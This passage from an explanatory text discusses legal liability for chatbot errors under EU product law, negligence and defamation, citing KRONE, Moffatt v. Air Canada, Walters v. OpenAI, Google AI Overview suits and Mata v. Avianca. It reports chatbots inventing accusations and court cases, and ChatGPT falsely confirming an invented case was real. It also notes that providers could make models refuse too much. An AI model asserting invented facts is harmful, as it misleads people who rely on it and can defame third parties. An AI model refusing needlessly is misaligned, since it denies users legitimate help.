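- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the injured person only has to show that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to show that there was no defect.
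- A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence for some products.

The last rule depends on what anybody could have known, not on what the manufacturer knew, so it is less of an excuse than it looks. Developers could hardly use it for hallucination in general, because researchers have described the problem at length.

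The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that people use only for work, and any data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. The maker of Matthias's self-adjusting lift couldn't escape liability by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings. But the executive stranded on the 34th floor would still get nothing, because the loss was purely financial. The woman's claim would probably fail for the same reason, since she has lost the price of a plaque.

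Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. The right answer is 5 milligrams, but the chatbot answers 50, and the patient takes that dose and ends up in hospital.

### The horseradish column

The nearest precedent involves a column in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung*, published on 31 December 2016, that recommended horseradish for rheumatic pain. According to Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Inaccurate article in newspaper is not defective product*, the column gave the treatment time in hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice, injured her skin and sued the publisher under the old directive.

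Austrian and German lawyers had long disagreed about such cases. As Mondaq describes the debate, some thought a publication could be a defective product only if it was physically dangerous, like a book with a toxic cover. Others thought the law must cover more than physical dangers such as protruding staples and toxic ink.

In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that inaccurate health advice in an article doesn't make the newspaper a defective product, even if a reader follows the advice and is injured. The court treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as its medium. Courts must assess defectiveness by a product's inherent characteristics, and the advice wasn't one of the newspaper's characteristics or about how to use it. An injured reader can still try to show that the publisher was negligent.

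The 2024 directive keeps this distinction between a product and what people read in it. In its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law), the legislators wrote that information is not a product and that product liability rules should therefore not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

### Is a false answer a defect or mere information?

The developer of the medical chatbot could argue that "take 50 milligrams" is information, like the horseradish advice. If a newspaper publisher isn't strictly liable for printing a false sentence, it seems arbitrary to hold a developer strictly liable for a false sentence its chatbot displays.

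The patient could reply that a person works out how long to leave horseradish on the skin and the newspaper prints the result, but the chatbot's software generated the dose itself. The same recital that excludes information describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Giving answers also seems to be an inherent characteristic of a chatbot, as giving readings is of a thermometer. If a medical thermometer shows 37 degrees when a child has a high fever, we wouldn't accept that only the information is wrong. The directive also counts the continuous supply of traffic data as a component of a navigation system, so supplying information can be part of how a product works.

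The patient seems to have the better argument, but it is stronger as a complaint about the system than about the sentence it produced. If the chatbot had correctly copied 50 milligrams from a misprinted reference book, the software would have worked but the information would have been wrong. If it tends to make doses up, the software is unsafe. She could support this claim by asking the chatbot a hundred similar questions. The public may not be entitled to expect a medical chatbot never to get a dose wrong, but it can surely expect more than confident guesses.

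A court could still side with the developer, because the recital doesn't distinguish information that a person wrote from information that a program generated. The directive would then cover a chatbot app that made a phone overheat and burn its owner but, oddly, not one whose answers led to poisonings, even though the app's only purpose is to give answers.

Even if the patient wins this point, a court may reduce her compensation if she was careless herself, for example by overlooking a packet that said 5 milligrams in large print. The developer couldn't rely on its terms of use to avoid paying, because the directive doesn't let contracts limit liability to an injured person.

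### A flight to a funeral

People who have only lost money usually need a different claim, such as negligence. The best-known chatbot case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't consider requests after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

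The tribunal treated the case as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its representation was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". So the famous argument that the chatbot was to blame is partly his reconstruction. He answered that the chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on it.

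Rivers also rejected the point about the link, because customers have no reason to think that one part of a website is more reliable than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (The two tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, but the decision gives the total as C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received ten dollars too little.)

The decision treats the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's own representation, so it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can assert anything. Treating an answer that way is easier to accept for a refund policy than for a bridge's opening date, because the airline makes its own refund rules and knew what they were. The museum didn't decide when the bridge opened, and perhaps nobody there knew the date.

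The reasoning about carelessness is thin. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but Air Canada had given him no evidence about how it built or tested the chatbot. A museum that could show it had tested its chatbot on a hundred local questions would have a better defence. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the ruling as a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially. The decision illustrates the negligence route well, but other courts needn't follow it.

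### Is it careless to release a system that makes things up?

A court in the American state of Georgia considered the developer's side more closely in *Walters v. OpenAI*. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a journalist called Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely answered that someone had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious from the start and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, but Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation.

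In May 2025, the judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds:

- The answer wasn't defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the information the model had.
- OpenAI wasn't at fault. Walters hadn't shown that it was negligent, or that it had acted with "actual malice". Public figures have to prove actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.
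- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he wasn't entitled to any other kind of damages.

The second ground is the most relevant to developers. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man wouldn't release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that publishers aren't negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. Otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every mistaken output, however much care it took, which would be strict liability. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, but he had none.

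This seems right as an account of negligence. We also thought Alder, the company that tested its chatbot and warned museums about the remaining errors, was blameless even though 2% of its answers were wrong. But we knew what Alder had done and could compare Alder with Birch and Cedar. In the Walters case, OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts were among the best in the industry, and nobody contradicted him.

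Goldman sees a problem with measuring OpenAI against its industry, because a company of that size largely sets the industry's standard. If every developer rewarded its models for guessing, none would fall short of that standard. But American courts haven't always accepted common practice as a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, the judges held the tugs' owners liable for not having radios that could have received the weather forecast, although most tugs then didn't have them. Someone suing a developer could similarly point to models that decline far more of the questions they can't answer.

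The ruling on warnings is more worrying, because if a general notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were always enough, developers would hardly ever be liable for defamation. But Cason's conclusion was about a reader who had good reasons to distrust this answer and did. It helps a developer much less when readers believe the chatbot.

### When people believe the answer, or the company has been told

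Newer American lawsuits have stronger facts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to its complaint, some of them said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The company sued Google in March 2025. If its account is correct, people believed the false answer and the company lost business because of it, neither of which was true for Walters.

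James Keene's suit against Google raises the question of what a company must do after a complaint. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is the subject of the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene then amended his complaint, alleging that the false statements continued until at least late that month, long after he had told Google about them.

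A complaint matters because it gives the company new knowledge. Nobody at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would accuse Walters of embezzlement, so it would have been hard to show actual malice. But once a company has read a letter explaining that a particular claim is false, it can no longer say it knew only about errors in general if its system keeps repeating the claim. The museum was in a similar position once the woman wrote to it about the bridge.

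Google also failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A ruling that a case can continue doesn't establish that Google defamed anybody, and Keene's allegations are unproven. But together these rulings make it harder to read the Walters decision as a general protection for AI companies.

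Similar disputes have reached courts outside the United States. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that linked him to criminal offences. He alleges that it led to a concert being cancelled, according to Search Engine Journal.

### Whose statement is an AI Overview?

German courts have focused on whether an AI Overview is Google's own statement. This matters because a search engine is usually liable for content on other people's websites only once it knows about a clear violation.

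In May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on a complaint from a publisher and its subsidiary. When someone entered the publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. It had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

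Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites. The judges disagreed, because the overview summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words and included claims that none of the sources contained. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges also noted that the victims would otherwise have nobody to sue over an invented claim, since no other website had made it.

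This answer differs from the one we reached about proxy assertions. Nobody at Google wanted to call the publisher a fraud, so it would be strange to say that Google was expressing its own opinion through the overview. But the judges didn't need to find any such intention. They had to decide who must answer for a statement that appears only on Google's page, and Google's control over the system is a good reason to choose Google.

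Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could discover that it's false. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link. This is a good reply to any company that advertises a chatbot as a way to save time and then blames users for not checking its answers.

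In this case the publishers sought an order to stop rather than compensation, and under German law they could get one without showing that Google was at fault. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. Such an order regulates what the company does, so it is more than a verdict on the overview. But like strict liability, it doesn't imply that the company was careless.

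The Munich ruling against Google may be hard to obey. The court held that switching off one answer wasn't enough, because the system might generate a similar one later (SKW Schwarz, *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged*, 2026). The ruling is also preliminary, and Google announced an appeal in June (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

Other German decisions have favoured Google. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons because the overview wasn't false when read in full, although the court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for incorrect ones. In June 2026, a Berlin court considered overviews that named a company's perfumes and listed cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz explain that every statement in the overviews linked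 to a matching search result, and that the judges didn't regard the overviews as Google's own use of the trade marks. Trade mark law has its own tests, so the Berlin ruling doesn't contradict the Munich one. But the two rulings suggest that the more an answer differs from its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the company's own.

The table compares the main decisions.

| Case | What the court had to decide | Did fault matter? | Outcome |
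|---|---|---|---|
| KRONE (2021) | Was the newspaper a defective product? | No | The publisher wasn't strictly liable |
| Moffatt (2024) | Did the airline negligently mislead a customer? | Yes | The airline had to pay |
| Walters (2025) | Did OpenAI defame a radio host? | Yes | OpenAI won |
| Munich (2026) | Must Google stop making false claims about the publishers? | No | Google had to stop, but announced an appeal |

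### People who pass the answer on

A person who repeats a chatbot's answer can be liable too. OpenAI's terms of service, quoted by the American think tank AEI, contractually require users to evaluate outputs for accuracy. Lawyers owe a stricter duty to the courts.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer for a passenger suing an airline used ChatGPT for research, and the brief cited court decisions that didn't exist. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, the reply was yes. Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for bad faith, because the lawyers had stood by the invented decisions after the airline and the court questioned them.

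The lawyer might have earned some sympathy at first for trusting ChatGPT, since it was new and he said he had taken it for a kind of search engine. Lawyers no longer have that excuse. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. The judges held that lawyers must check such research, whether they used AI themselves or relied on someone who had, and they referred him to his regulator.

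These rules apply to lawyers because judges have to be able to rely on what lawyers tell them. The woman who ordered the plaque has no such professional duty. But if her plaque had accused a local builder of bribery instead of giving the wrong date, he could have sued her for defamation. If she had replied that the claim came from a chatbot, that would have been a reason to ask how much she had done to check it.

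### A duty to reduce careless speech

All these cases began with someone who had suffered enough to complain. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell are more concerned about errors that nobody complains about. They use "careless speech" for answers that sound plausible and confident but contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They think such answers could gradually damage a society's shared knowledge, even if no single answer does much harm.

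Lawsuits are badly suited to this problem. If a chatbot misinforms a million people and each loses 20 pence worth of time, they lose £200,000 in total, but nobody goes to court over 20 pence. Wachter and her colleagues found that existing European duties to tell the truth are mostly limited to particular professions and sectors. They propose that providers of language models have a legal duty to minimise careless speech. The duty would apply before anyone was harmed and would cover the model's general behaviour.

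The proposal fits the moral case for a developer's duty of care, since both concern rates of error rather than single answers. It would reach further than the product liability directive because it wouldn't require an injury. But nothing like it seems close to becoming law in Europe. The European Commission proposed a more modest directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI where someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

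One objection, which also applies to a ban on negligent falsehoods, is that somebody would have to decide what is true. A government that could fine developers for false answers about its own record would be tempted to misuse that power. This is a strong reason not to let officials judge individual answers on disputed questions. It is a much weaker reason not to require a provider to test its model, publish the results and stop rewarding guesses, because a regulator can check whether the provider has done so without ruling on political questions.

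In the United States, the duty would also face a constitutional objection. If chatbot answers are protected speech, as TechFreedom argues, courts would be suspicious of a law that penalised false answers in general. American law punishes some falsehoods, including fraud and defamation, but these normally harm somebody in particular. A duty to disclose error rates might survive more easily than a duty to reduce errors, although companies can object to compelled disclosures too.

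Providers might also protect themselves by making their models refuse too many questions or hedge every answer, so useless refusals would have to count as failures under the duty too.

"Careless" is also vaguer than "false". An answer can be careless because it leaves something out or sounds too certain, and experts will often disagree about how much detail is enough. The law already uses vague words such as "reasonable", which courts usually clarify by building up examples over many cases. A regulator could start with clear cases, such as a model that gives three different opening dates for the same bridge, each with complete confidence, and could act before anyone relied on one of those dates.
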